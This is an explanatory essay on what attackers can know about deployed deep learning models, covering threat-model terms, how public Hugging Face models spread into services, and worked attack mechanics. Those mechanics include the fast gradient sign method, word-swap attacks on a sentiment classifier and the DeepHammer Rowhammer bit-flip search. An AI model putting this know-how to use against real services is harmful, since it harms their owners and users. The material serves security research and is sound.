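# How organisations deploy public and cloud-trained deep learning models, and what this tells attackers

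## What an attacker can know about a deployed model

A deep learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Training a large model from scratch takes more data, hardware and time than most organisations have. Many therefore download a finished model, adapt a downloaded one to their own task, or train a published design on a cloud provider's machines. Security researchers often cite these practices when they study an attacker who already knows all or much of a deployed model, reasoning that if the model came from a public source, the attacker can use the same source. How far that reasoning holds depends on exactly what the attacker knows, and researchers use the terms for this knowledge in conflicting ways.

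### From a public file to a deployed classifier

Suppose a seed company adds a feature to its app that names a flower from a photograph, choosing among 102 species. The company is the *model owner*, the organisation that puts the model into service, whether or not it trained the model. It picks ResNet-50, a widely used design for image recognition. A model's *architecture* is its design, meaning the number and kind of layers and the connections between them. The architecture fixes which calculations the model makes but not the numbers in them, which are the *weights*. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) counts 23.5 million weights in a ResNet-50 that sorts images into ten classes. Together, the architecture and weights determine what the model computes for any photograph.

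The company starts with a model that someone else has already *pretrained*. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining as a stage in which a developer starts with random weights and adjusts them on a large dataset, usually for weeks or months, until the model has general knowledge. A pretrained model whose weights anyone can download is a *public base model* (many people call it open-weight). The seed company downloads one and *fine-tunes* it, which means training it further on the company's own labelled flower photographs. It can update every layer, or freeze some and update the rest.

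The natural place to divide an image classifier's layers is near the end. The *backbone* is the large pretrained part that turns an image into features, a list of 2,048 numbers for a ResNet-50. The *head* is a small, task-specific part that turns those features into one score per species. A one-layer head for 102 species needs 2,048 × 102 weights plus 102 offsets, or about 209,000 numbers, which is less than one per cent of the model. If the company trains only the head, more than 99 per cent of its deployed weights exactly match a file on a public website. If it fine-tunes every layer, hardly any will match exactly, though many may have changed only slightly.

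The company then puts the classifier on a cloud server and keeps the fine-tuned weights private. The app reaches it through an API, an interface that accepts a photograph and returns an answer. The standard victim in *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) is an owner with this arrangement, who fine-tunes an open-source image classifier with public weights, hides the fine-tuned model behind a cloud API and charges for each query.

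### Levels of knowledge

An attacker who wants the app to misname a flower can use an *adversarial example*, an input with small changes computed to cause an error. For a photograph $x$ with true label $c(x)$ and a classifier $f$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) \neq c(x)$, and keeps its size, $\|\delta\|_p$, below a limit $\epsilon$ so that nobody notices it. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how the model's error responds to each pixel (the gradient), nudge all the pixels in the direction that raises the error, and repeat. Without the weights, the attacker cannot do this calculation on the deployed model itself.

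A *white-box* attacker knows the deployed model's architecture and weights. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, uses the same definition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead requires full knowledge of the system, including its training data and any defences the owner has added. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) leaves defences out of its definition of "white-box" and calls an attacker who also knows them "transparent-box".

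A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs to the deployed model and see its outputs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 nominally black-box attacks on image classifiers and found widely varying assumptions about what the attacker knows and what the API returns. Some APIs return only the top label, others the scores of the top few classes, and others every score. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) had already criticised many "black box" papers for allowing differing amounts of inside knowledge, and recommended that each paper state what access it gives the attacker.

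Attackers who lack a deployed model's weights often work on a *surrogate*, a stand-in model whose weights they have. They compute an adversarial example on the surrogate and then try it on the target. If it works there too, the attack *transfers*. According to Suya and colleagues, success depends on how similar the two models are, especially in their boundaries between classes, and on whether the attack exploits something more general than a quirk of the surrogate. Public models are convenient surrogates, and *PubDef* (2023) bases its threat model on them. Its attackers have white-box access to every public model for the same task but cannot train their own. They can send the target finished adversarial inputs but cannot refine them through repeated queries.

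A *no-box* attacker gets no feedback from the deployed model while preparing the attack. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) adds that the attacker has neither the weights nor the training data, and *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the attacker only some samples that the target very probably classifies correctly. But an attacker without feedback can still have inside knowledge. In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), the attacker sends no queries but knows a set of models that includes the target. That set can range from the target alone to every network of the DenseNet design. The term "no-box" is clearer if it describes only feedback. Someone who has never used the seed company's app, but has read on the company's blog which base model the app uses, is then a no-box attacker with partial knowledge of the model.

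### What "gray-box" leaves open

Partial knowledge of this kind, such as the identity of the public base model or the training recipe, makes an attacker *gray-box*, but the term covers many cases. *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes an attacker's knowledge as four items, $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. If the attacker either has or lacks each item, there are already fourteen combinations between knowing everything and knowing nothing.

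Papers on defences tend to assume that the attacker knows nearly everything. In *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021), the gray-box attacker knows the victim model but is unaware that a defence protects it. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of data-poisoning attacks, describes a similar attacker, who knows the architecture, parameters and training data but not the defence. By contrast, the attacker in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) fully understands the defence, which shuffles the pixels of each image according to a secret key. This attacker also has the architecture, the public pretrained model and the training data, but cannot reproduce the model that the owner fine-tuned with the key without having the key itself.

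In other papers, "gray-box" implies much less knowledge. *Invisible Hands* (2025) gives its gray-box attacker only the architecture, on the grounds that architectures are usually public while owners guard weights that cost millions to train. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) requires the attacker to know at least the public backbone and its weights. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) uses "grey-box" as another name for transfer attacks, so the term there describes a method rather than what the attacker knows.

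In the seed company's case, the gray-box attacker of Liu and colleagues would hold all of the flower classifier's weights, while the one in *Invisible Hands* would know that it is a ResNet-50. An attack that succeeds for the first attacker is no evidence about the second, although Vassilev and colleagues list both situations under the same heading. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) sensibly concludes that a gray-box paper has to state what its attacker does and does not know. Authors do not reliably do this. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing models and found that only a minority defined a threat model explicitly. The reviewers had to infer most of the other threat models from the experiments.

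### A notation for partial knowledge

Arakelyan and colleagues offer a way to spell it out. They describe a model as

$$M = M(D,\; W,\; B(W_B),\; F(T, Z)),$$

where $D$ is the dataset used for training, $W$ the weights of the finished model, and $B$ the pretrained backbone with its public weights $W_B$. $F$ is the tuning method, which has two components: the mode $T$ (whether the owner tuned the whole network or only the last layers) and the depth $Z$ (how many layers the owner put on top of the backbone). A *unit of release*, $R(M(\ldots))$, is the same list as the attacker has it, with an asterisk for every unknown item. The least that counts as gray-box in their experiments is

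$$R(M(\ast,\; \ast,\; B(W_B),\; \ast)),$$

an attacker who knows the backbone and nothing else. (Their own worked example attaches the word "mode" to $Z$, which looks like a slip; the definition gives it to $T$.)

Several people might take an interest in the flower classifier, which the company made by training a one-layer head on a public ResNet-50:

| Attacker | $D$ | $W$ | $B$ | $T$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
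| Stranger who has only used the app | ∗ | ∗ | ∗ | ∗ | ∗ |
| Reader of a blog post that names the base model | ∗ | ∗ | known | ∗ | ∗ |
| Listener at a talk that also explains the tuning | ∗ | ∗ | known | known | known |
| Contractor who has the photographs and the full recipe | known | ∗ | known | known | known |
| Thief with the deployed file, who has matched its backbone to the public one | ∗ | known | known | known | known |

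Arakelyan and colleagues reserve "white-box" for an attacker who has every item, so the thief, who lacks the photographs, is gray-box. Yet the thief can run the company's exact model at home and compute any gradient, which the contractor cannot do. For most attacks on a finished model, $W$ matters more than the other entries, so the simpler definition of white-box, access to the architecture and weights, is more useful here. The notation also does not cover defences or what the attacker is able to do.

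### Knowledge and capability

Vassilev and colleagues treat an attacker's capability as a separate dimension from knowledge. Their list covers control over the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use and the source code, as well as the ability to send queries. Suya and colleagues illustrate how much knowledge and capability can differ with a model that runs inside an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own computer. The attacker can query the model without limit but cannot read its weights.

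Bit-flip attacks require both knowledge of a model and access to the machine it runs on. The attacker changes individual bits of the model's weights while they sit in memory, often through Rowhammer, a technique that reads certain memory rows so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *TFL* (2026), an attack of this kind on language models, assumes that the attacker shares a machine with the victim model and has white-box knowledge, which shows which bits to flip (typically fewer than 50). Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, put the vulnerable bits at less than 0.01 per cent of the total, and random flips seldom do any harm. A tenant on the seed company's server who knows nothing about the classifier would therefore mostly flip bits that do not matter, while someone who has learned about the classifier from the company's blog cannot flip any bits without access to the server.

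### Three relations to a public model

How much an outsider can fill in on the unit of release depends on how the deployed model is related to a public one.

An *unchanged copy* has the same weights as a public file. If the seed company had needed only a general-purpose classifier and had deployed the download unchanged, anyone who identified the file would have all of $W$.

A *derivative* is the result of further training on a public base model. The flower classifier is one. Its $W_B$ is public but its $W$ is not, and the distance between them depends on the tuning. That distance can also change over time. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* allows for owners who keep fine-tuning on the data they serve, which changes the weights in ways no outsider can track.

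A *replica* is a model that the owner has trained afresh to a published architecture and recipe. Its weights differ from those in every public file, because training starts from random numbers and small changes in procedure lead to different results. Arakelyan and colleagues obtained models with matching descriptions but different weights by changing only the batch size, the number of examples per training step. An attacker who has the whole recipe for a replica can train a similar model but can't reproduce its exact weights.

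Cloud training raises a separate issue from public files. If the provider stores the seed company's finished weights, that is a *held copy*, and what an attacker can know from it depends on who can open it.

### The argument from deployment habits

White-box analysis has one justification that makes no claim about practice. Vassilev and colleagues call its assumptions very strong and give the test against a worst-case adversary as the main reason to make them. The argument from deployment habits aims higher, at the conclusion that such attackers are realistic. Yan and colleagues put it in a sentence: since the victim may employ popular open-source models, the attacker knows the architecture, weights, gradients and training data. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), which studies how to reconstruct training examples from a released model, defends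 its setting as realistic partly because base models usually have standard architectures and public weights. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (2023) makes the general point that public weights and training procedures give attackers an advantage that closed models deny them. Written out with its intermediate steps, the argument runs:

1. The deployed model is a public model, or the owner built it from one or from a published recipe.
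2. The attacker can learn which.
3. What is public carries over to the deployed model well enough for the attack.
4. The attacker has the access that the attack needs.

Therefore white-box or gray-box analysis describes a real risk.

All four premises must hold at once for the same deployment, and what each requires varies with the case. Everything carries over to an unchanged copy, so the attacker's work is to find the right file. How much carries over to a derivative depends on the attack. A doctored photograph of a tulip transfers if the public backbone and the fine-tuned model make the same mistake, whereas a bit-flip attack planned on the public file works only if the same few bits are critical in the deployed weights. Only the architecture and the recipe carry over to a replica. The access an attacker needs also varies with the attack. Anyone with the seed company's app can upload the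 photograph, but flipping a bit requires a foothold on the server.

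## How organisations take models from public repositories

Some organisations take their models, or the models they build on, from a public source, mainly Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish or download a model. Suppose the seed company wants to sort its customers' reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. It picks lxyuan/distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier that the user lxyuan published on the site. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed this model through open-source code, software packages and live web apps, so its path into service is unusually easy to trace.

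### What a repository holds

A model's page on Hugging Face is a *repository*, a folder of files and their past versions. The weight files take up nearly all the space. A short configuration file names the architecture and gives its dimensions, such as the number of layers. A model that reads text also needs a *tokenizer*, which cuts text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number. An image model instead has settings for resizing the picture and scaling its pixel values. The publisher describes the model's purpose, training and test results on a *model card*, and a licence states what others may do with the files.

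An attacker can rebuild the network from the weight files and the configuration. The attacker also needs the tokenizer or image settings, because a gradient is only useful if the network gets the same input numbers as it does in the owner's service. The model card often names the backbone ($B$ in the notation of Arakelyan and colleagues), and sometimes the training data ($D$) and the tuning method ($F$).

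Of these, the training data is increasingly hard to find. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the full data recipe that the usual definition of open source AI requires. The lack of training data hinders an attacker who wants to train a replica, but does little to hinder one who already has the weights and wants to create a misleading input.

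Publishers store model weights in several formats. A file in Python's pickle format can run arbitrary code when a program opens it, a danger the newer SafeTensors format avoids. Nguyen and colleagues' study includes the sentiment classifier because a scanner flagged its pickle file. Other users have fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those have moved to SafeTensors. A malicious file threatens the model owner who downloads it, which is a different problem from an outsider studying the same model, but the flagged models also provide good data on how public models spread.

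Many repositories hold an altered version of somebody else's model. One common alteration is *quantization*, which rounds the weights so that each takes up fewer bits and the model fits on cheaper hardware. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes the people and companies who quantize, fine-tune and repackage models as a new layer between the original developers and the users. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary and so a weak source, reports 28,531 conversions to one popular format of models from Qwen, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's own developers published 54 of them. An attacker who knows that a service runs a particular Qwen model may therefore have a copy whose weights differ slightly from the service's. A doctored input may still work despite the rounding, but a bit-flip attack tolerates much less difference between the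 two copies.

### Loading a model by name

Developers seldom download these files by hand. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, the seed company's programmer can pass the repository name "lxyuan/distilbert-student" to the function `from_pretrained`. The library finds the repository, reads its configuration and builds a network of the right shape. It then downloads the weights, copies them into the network and keeps the files on disk so that the program does not have to download them each time it starts.

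Unless the programmer specifies a version, the library checks the repository each time it loads the model online and downloads any changed files. If lxyuan replaces the weights in June, a program that has been running since May keeps the old ones until it restarts, while a program that starts in July gets the new ones. Until that restart, two companies can be running different models under the same name. An outsider can usually get the older files from the repository's history, but has to know that a company may still be running them.

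Nguyen and colleagues studied how programmers load models, using 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 open-source projects that refer to a flagged model. They converted each file into a graph of its function calls and data flows, then searched for recurring patterns around the model's name. In the simplest pattern, the name goes straight into the loading function. In others, the programmer stores it in a variable, passes it through another function or makes the loading depend on a condition. None of the patterns included a check on where the model came from. Some programmers also switched on an option that lets code from the repository run on their machine.

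When a programmer loads a model this way, its name appears in the source code as plain text, so anyone who can read the code can look up the model. Attackers can therefore find out which models many open-source projects use. The seed company's server code is private, so an outsider would have to find the name some other way.

### Where the model runs

The company can run the classifier on its own servers, rent servers, or pay a hosting company to run it. At high volume, running a model in-house can be much cheaper. Stripe, a payments company, handles 50 million requests a day and cut the cost of running its models by 73 per cent when it began serving open ones with vLLM, an open-source program for running models. The Japanese technology site @IT takes this example from Mozilla's report in *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). Business Standard's *Open models match closed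 AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* adds that an organisation with its own installation takes on responsibility for security, updates and legal compliance.

A rented server runs the same files on a cloud provider's hardware, possibly alongside other customers' programs. The bit-flip attack *TFL* assumes this setup.

A hosting company loads the model on its own machines and sells the answers. Many developers reach such hosts through OpenRouter, a service that forwards their requests. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handles 25 trillion *tokens* (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a week. Open models' share of these tokens rose from about a third in late 2025 to more than half by mid-2026, according to @IT, though Business Standard reports that they do not lead in the number of requests.

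Customers of a host normally choose a model by name, but that name may not be its real one. In June 2026, "Owl Alpha" was among the five most used models on OpenRouter, with 11 trillion tokens. The public learned only on 30 June that it was LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. People who use an app built on a hosted model may not see a model name at all.

### What "free use" permits

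A public model's licence determines what anyone who downloads it may legally do with it. A *permissive* licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets anyone run the model, modify it and sell a service based on it, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices with any copies they pass on. According to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), Hugging Face found that more than 80 per cent of Chinese models above 20 billion weights have fairly permissive licences.

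Other licences restrict who may use the model, or how. The French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5 under a modified MIT licence with what Tech.eu calls a revenue carve-out, which excludes companies with revenue above a set limit from the free terms. The seed company might be able to use the model for free, while a large retailer would need a separate agreement. Developers can use either kind of licence without releasing the training data or code. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that when developers release neither, the choices they made become the defaults for everyone who builds on their models.

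Some licences also require users to name the base model, which could reveal it to attackers even if the owner would rather keep it secret. For example, Meta's Llama 3 licence (2024) requires anyone who offers a product or service that uses the model to prominently display "Built with Meta Llama 3" on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. If they fine-tune the model and make the result available, they must begin its name with "Llama 3".

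Permissive licences reveal less, because they require a notice only when someone passes on a copy. If the seed company runs an MIT-licensed model on its server, its customers receive only answers, so the company does not have to give them the notice. If it puts the same model inside the app, every customer receives a copy, and the notice must go with it. Under the Llama 3 terms, the company would have to name the model in both cases. Even then, an attacker would learn only the model family, not which size the company used or how it tuned its version. Some owners will also ignore the rule.

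### Why owners reuse models

Pretraining a large model costs far more than adapting one. A common estimate for the number of arithmetic operations in training a language model is

$$C \approx 6\,n\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of weights and $t$ the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how the weight should change. Take a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text. Then $C$ is about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need 500,000 hours, which at an assumed $2 an hour comes to $1 million. That is the price of a single successful run, before salaries, data and failed attempts.

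Fine-tuning all the weights of the same model on 10 million tokens of the company's own text takes $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations by the same formula, or 20 minutes on the same processor. The seed company would have to spend a million dollars to train a model roughly equivalent to the one it can download for free, and it would still need to fine-tune that model.

Owners reuse models because of cost, but they still have to choose which one. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry*, Jiang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners about how they choose models on Hugging Face. Besides performance, practitioners valued provenance (who made the model, and from what), reproducibility (whether others can obtain the published results) and portability (whether the model will run in other software and on other hardware). They often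 found that this information was missing, or that a model performed worse than its publisher claimed. Twelve interviews from the site's earlier years cannot show how common each habit is today, but they suggest that owners favour well-documented models, whose documentation an attacker can also read.

More recently, Mozilla commissioned a survey of more than 950 developers, who ranked cost and privacy as their main reasons for choosing a model. Open models help protect privacy because an organisation can run one without sending customers' data to another company. In the same survey, 31 per cent of buyers prioritised licensing terms and 26 per cent prioritised ownership.

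### The scale in 2026

Hugging Face reported on its own site three times in 2026. The spring edition counted more than 2 million public models (Hugging Face, 2026). The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 gives the main totals from the summer edition in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), and the analyst firm Constellation Research quotes that edition's figures for derivative models. The totals for the autumn edition come from *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

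| Edition | Public models | Concentration of downloads | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring (March) | over 2 million | top 200 models: 49.6% | over 113,000 |
| Summer (August) | 2.96 million | top 1.5% of models: 99.2% | 151,448 |
| Autumn (November) | over 3 million | not given | over 170,000 |

The top 1.5 per cent in the summer edition is about 44,000 models, so the other 2.9 million together accounted for less than 1 per cent of downloads. This concentration gives an attacker a shortlist of models to guess from. The figures for the least popular models differ sharply between the two editions. In the spring edition, Hugging Face reported that about half of all models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and in the summer edition it reported 85.6 per cent. Even if every model added in between had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about two-thirds,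 so Hugging Face probably counted differently the second time.

Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for one per cent. In 2025 the median downloaded model had 406 million weights, while a minority of very large models pulled the mean up to 20.8 billion. A model with fewer than a billion weights runs on an ordinary computer, so an attacker who has identified one can study it without expensive hardware. Many of the popular models are old. Of the 25 most downloaded in The AI Wire's summary, 13 are from 2022 and none are from 2026.

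Large language models have their own ranking. For *The ATOM Report* (2026), Lambert and Brand followed about 1,500 of them and left out image generators and the small models that only convert text into features. By March 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models 942 million times and Meta's Llama models 476 million times. (The report gives the total for all the models it follows both as over 3 billion and as 2.04 billion. The smaller figure matches the sum of its counts for China, the United States and Europe.)

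The most popular base model has changed quickly. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44 per cent in August 2024 to 11 per cent. The most likely base for a deployed model therefore depends on the model's age.

Counts of derivative models depend heavily on how a derivative is defined. In the spring edition, Hugging Face found over 113,000 models derived from Qwen and over 200,000 tagged with Qwen's name. Alibaba told Bloomberg that there were more than 300,000, a figure that Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* repeats. Lambert and Brand rely on a tag that names the parent model, count only derivatives with more than five downloads, and exclude files that only convert a model to another format. They still attribute most of an odd spike in June 2024 to spam. None of these methods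 can count a model that its owner fine-tunes and keeps private, such as the seed company's flower classifier.

### From downloads to deployments

Lambert and Brand define a download as any request for a model file from Hugging Face's servers, so one person can account for many downloads. Software teams often use automated pipelines that rebuild and test a program after every change, and a pipeline may fetch the model each time. Bots add more requests, and Diario TI notes that Hugging Face warns of double counting when someone downloads an entire repository. Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the download figure on a model's page covers only the previous 30 days.

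Other habits lower the download count. A company can download a model once, copy it to a thousand servers and never contact Hugging Face again. Cloud providers keep their own copies for customers, and some users download from other sites, such as ModelScope. Lambert and Brand argue that downloads still follow the same trends as other evidence on usage. That is a fair reason to use downloads to rank popular models, but they can't be used to count deployments, because neither the number of repeated requests nor the number of copies inside companies is known.

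To look for signs of actual use, Nguyen and colleagues searched code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1 per cent) in at least one project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 projects. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 projects, was a tiny test model that programmers mostly use in automated pipelines. A mention in code therefore does not necessarily mean that a running service uses the model.

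The sentiment classifier came next, with 594 mentions in 449 projects. One of these projects is activepieces, whose developers use the model in a plug-in and publish the program as a *container image*, a ready-made package that anyone can install and run. A company could install that package and have the classifier on its servers without visiting the model's page. Across the study, 68 flagged models appeared in projects that had published a total of 185 packages.

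Nguyen and colleagues also searched Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where people run web apps for others to use. They found 657 flagged models in 1,239 apps, and the sentiment classifier alone in 82. Using a model in an app is closer to deployment than downloading it, because visitors can send inputs to the app. Fine-tuning was rarer. Only 136 of the flagged models had published derivatives, and 43 of the 419 derivatives were also flagged.

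These figures show that the same public file can turn up in hundreds of separate projects, sometimes inside a package whose users never chose the model. The figures cover only flagged models in public code. They do not measure how often companies use public models in general, because flagged models are not a random sample and most company code is private.

Surveys can cover private systems directly. Among the developers in Mozilla's survey who were adding AI features to an application, 79 per cent used open models, according to @IT, and most of those also used closed models. Of the open-model users, 51 per cent had reached production, which implies that about 40 per cent of all these developers had an open model in production. Among closed-model users, 63 per cent had reached production. The share of open-model users reaching production differed little by company size, at 53 per cent in small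 companies and 57 per cent in large ones. For closed-model users, it rose from 54 to 73 per cent.

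## Public models deployed unchanged

Suppose the seed company runs its sentiment classifier, lxyuan/distilbert-student, unchanged from Hugging Face. The company's website publishes every review the model marks as favourable and sends the others to an employee. A prankster who wants to get an insulting review onto the website, and has worked out which file the company uses, can download the same file. The prankster then has the architecture and every weight of the deployed model, and so becomes a white-box attacker without breaking into the company's systems.

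The prankster can run the model on a laptop and try ten thousand versions of the insult before submitting one. Because the company receives only that one review, it would not detect the attempts by limiting the number of reviews per customer or looking for series of nearly identical ones. The prankster can also see the model's exact score for each version and calculate which words to change, whereas the website shows only whether a review appeared.

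### How a gradient guides an attack

That calculation relies on the *gradient*, a list with one number per input, which gives how quickly the output changes when that input alone changes slightly. Take a classifier for pictures of just two pixels, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. It computes the score

$$s = 4x_1 - x_2 - 1$$

and answers "tulip" if the score is positive and "poppy" if it is negative. The picture (0.5, 0.6) scores 0.4, so the answer is "tulip". The gradient is

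$$\nabla_x s = \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_1},\; \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_2}\right) = (4,\, -1).$$

A small change to the first pixel therefore has four times the effect of the same change to the second, and in the opposite direction. Now suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1, so that nobody notices. There are four ways to change both pixels by the full amount:

| First pixel | Second pixel | New score | Answer |
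|---|---|---|---|
| darker | brighter | −0.1 | poppy |
| darker | darker | 0.1 | tulip |
| brighter | brighter | 0.7 | tulip |
| brighter | darker | 0.9 | tulip |

Only the first works, and the attacker can read it off the signs of the gradient without trying any of them. With two pixels, guessing would soon succeed too. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, so there are $2^{150{,}528}$ such patterns, and the gradient still picks one out in a single calculation. This is the *fast gradient sign method*:

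$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the change to the picture, $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed per value, and $J$ the error of a model with weights $\theta$ on a picture $x$ whose correct label is $y$. In the two-pixel classifier the gradient of the score is the same for every picture. In a deep network it varies from picture to picture, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate after each.

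Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, computed a single faint pattern, at most 5 per cent as strong as the image, and added it to 50,000 photographs. The pattern changed the label of 84 to 91 per cent of the photographs, depending on the network, whereas random noise of the same strength lowered accuracy only slightly. They used the same pattern against four networks of different designs, so the attack transfers.

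Text needs an extra step because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient for those numbers shows which words affect the score most. The prankster replaces those words, runs the review through the local copy again and keeps the replacements that move the score in the intended direction.

An attacker can also calculate a gradient for the weights. If the picture stays fixed and the two-pixel classifier's first weight, which is 4, changes slightly, the score changes by $x_1$, or 0.5, times as much. Developers use these gradients to train a model. Someone who can alter the weights of a running model can use the gradients to find the most damaging change.

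### What a flipped bit does to a weight

While a model runs, its weights are stored in the computer's memory as rows of bits, and the Rowhammer attack can flip some of those bits. Researchers who study such alterations are unusually open about assuming that the attacker knows the weights.

Many owners store each weight as an 8-bit whole number to save space. In the usual notation, *two's complement*, the eight bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the number is the sum of the values whose bit is 1. The number 5 is 00000101, or 4 + 1. If the top bit flips, it becomes 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. If the bottom bit flips, 5 only becomes 4. The actual weight is the whole number multiplied by a small step, so with a step of 0.01, flipping the top bit changes a weight of 0.05 to −1.23.

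A single bit flip can change a 16-bit floating-point weight far more than an 8-bit one. The 16-bit format resembles scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and five for the exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. One weight that large can dominate its layer's output. An 8-bit weight always stays within a narrow range, so a single flip seldom matters, and an attacker has to find several that do harm together.

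Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, measured how hard it is to find damaging bits by chance. They flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-20, a small image classifier with about 2.2 million bits of weights, and its accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent. When they used the weights to choose which bits to flip, 21 flips, or about one bit in 100,000, were enough to reduce the model to random guessing.

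### DeepHammer and its two reasons

Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights, for two reasons. Training is expensive, so running a service on a public pretrained model is, in their words, "the trending practice". Even when a model is private, an attacker may be able to recover its weights from physical traces, such as the processor's power use or electromagnetic signals.

The first reason, the argument from deployment habits, works only for unchanged copies, since fine-tuning changes the weights. The second reason covers private models too, so it would make the model's origin irrelevant. The attacker in *DeepHammer* also has a third way to learn the weights, which is to copy them, because the attack requires permission to read the weight file on the victim's machine. The attack therefore does not depend on public models, even though the paper appeals to them.

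To prepare, the attacker tests their own part of the memory to find which cells flip, and searches their own copy of the model for harmful bits. They run labelled examples through the copy and calculate the gradient of the error for each stored bit, $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial b$. They shortlist the bits with the largest gradients in each layer, flip each one in turn in the copy, and measure how much accuracy falls. Then they keep the most damaging bit that they can flip in memory, and repeat the search with that bit already changed. Finding a suitable set of bits takes about two minutes.

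Yao and colleagues then carried out the flips on a real computer with DDR3 memory, a type that was already old in 2020. They tested twelve combinations of model and task. Between 2 and 24 flips reduced every model to roughly the level of guessing, or below it:

| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 1,000 kinds of object | 72.0% | 0.19% | 2 |
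| ResNet-50 | 1,000 kinds of object | 75.6% | 0.17% | 23 |
| ResNet-20 | 10 kinds of object | 90.7% | 10.9% | 21 |
| VGG-11 | 12 kinds of spoken command | 96.4% | 3.4% | 5 |

After the preparation, each attack took less than ten minutes. The owner cannot easily prevent an attack by guarding the most sensitive bits. The researchers treated the bits that the search had chosen as if they were protected, then searched again. They repeated this ten times, and the later sets of bits did about as much damage as the first. However, unintended extra flips weakened the attack.

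The memory was also unusually easy to attack, with about 600,000 cells that could be flipped. To imitate better chips, Yao and colleagues limited the search to a random sample of those cells. With one cell in a thousand, the attack still ruined two of the four models they tried but failed on the other two, including ResNet-20. An unrestricted search needed only 20 flips for ResNet-20, but the attacker could not make those flips in the restricted memory, despite knowing which bits to target.

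Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, worked out how tight this restriction is. Computers divide memory into pages, each with $S = 32{,}768$ bits, enough for 4,096 weights of 8 bits. Suppose that $n$ cells in an average page can flip, and that the attacker has $N$ pages to choose from. The chance that at least one page allows all of $k$ chosen flips is about

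$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{n-i}{S-i}\right)^{N}.$$

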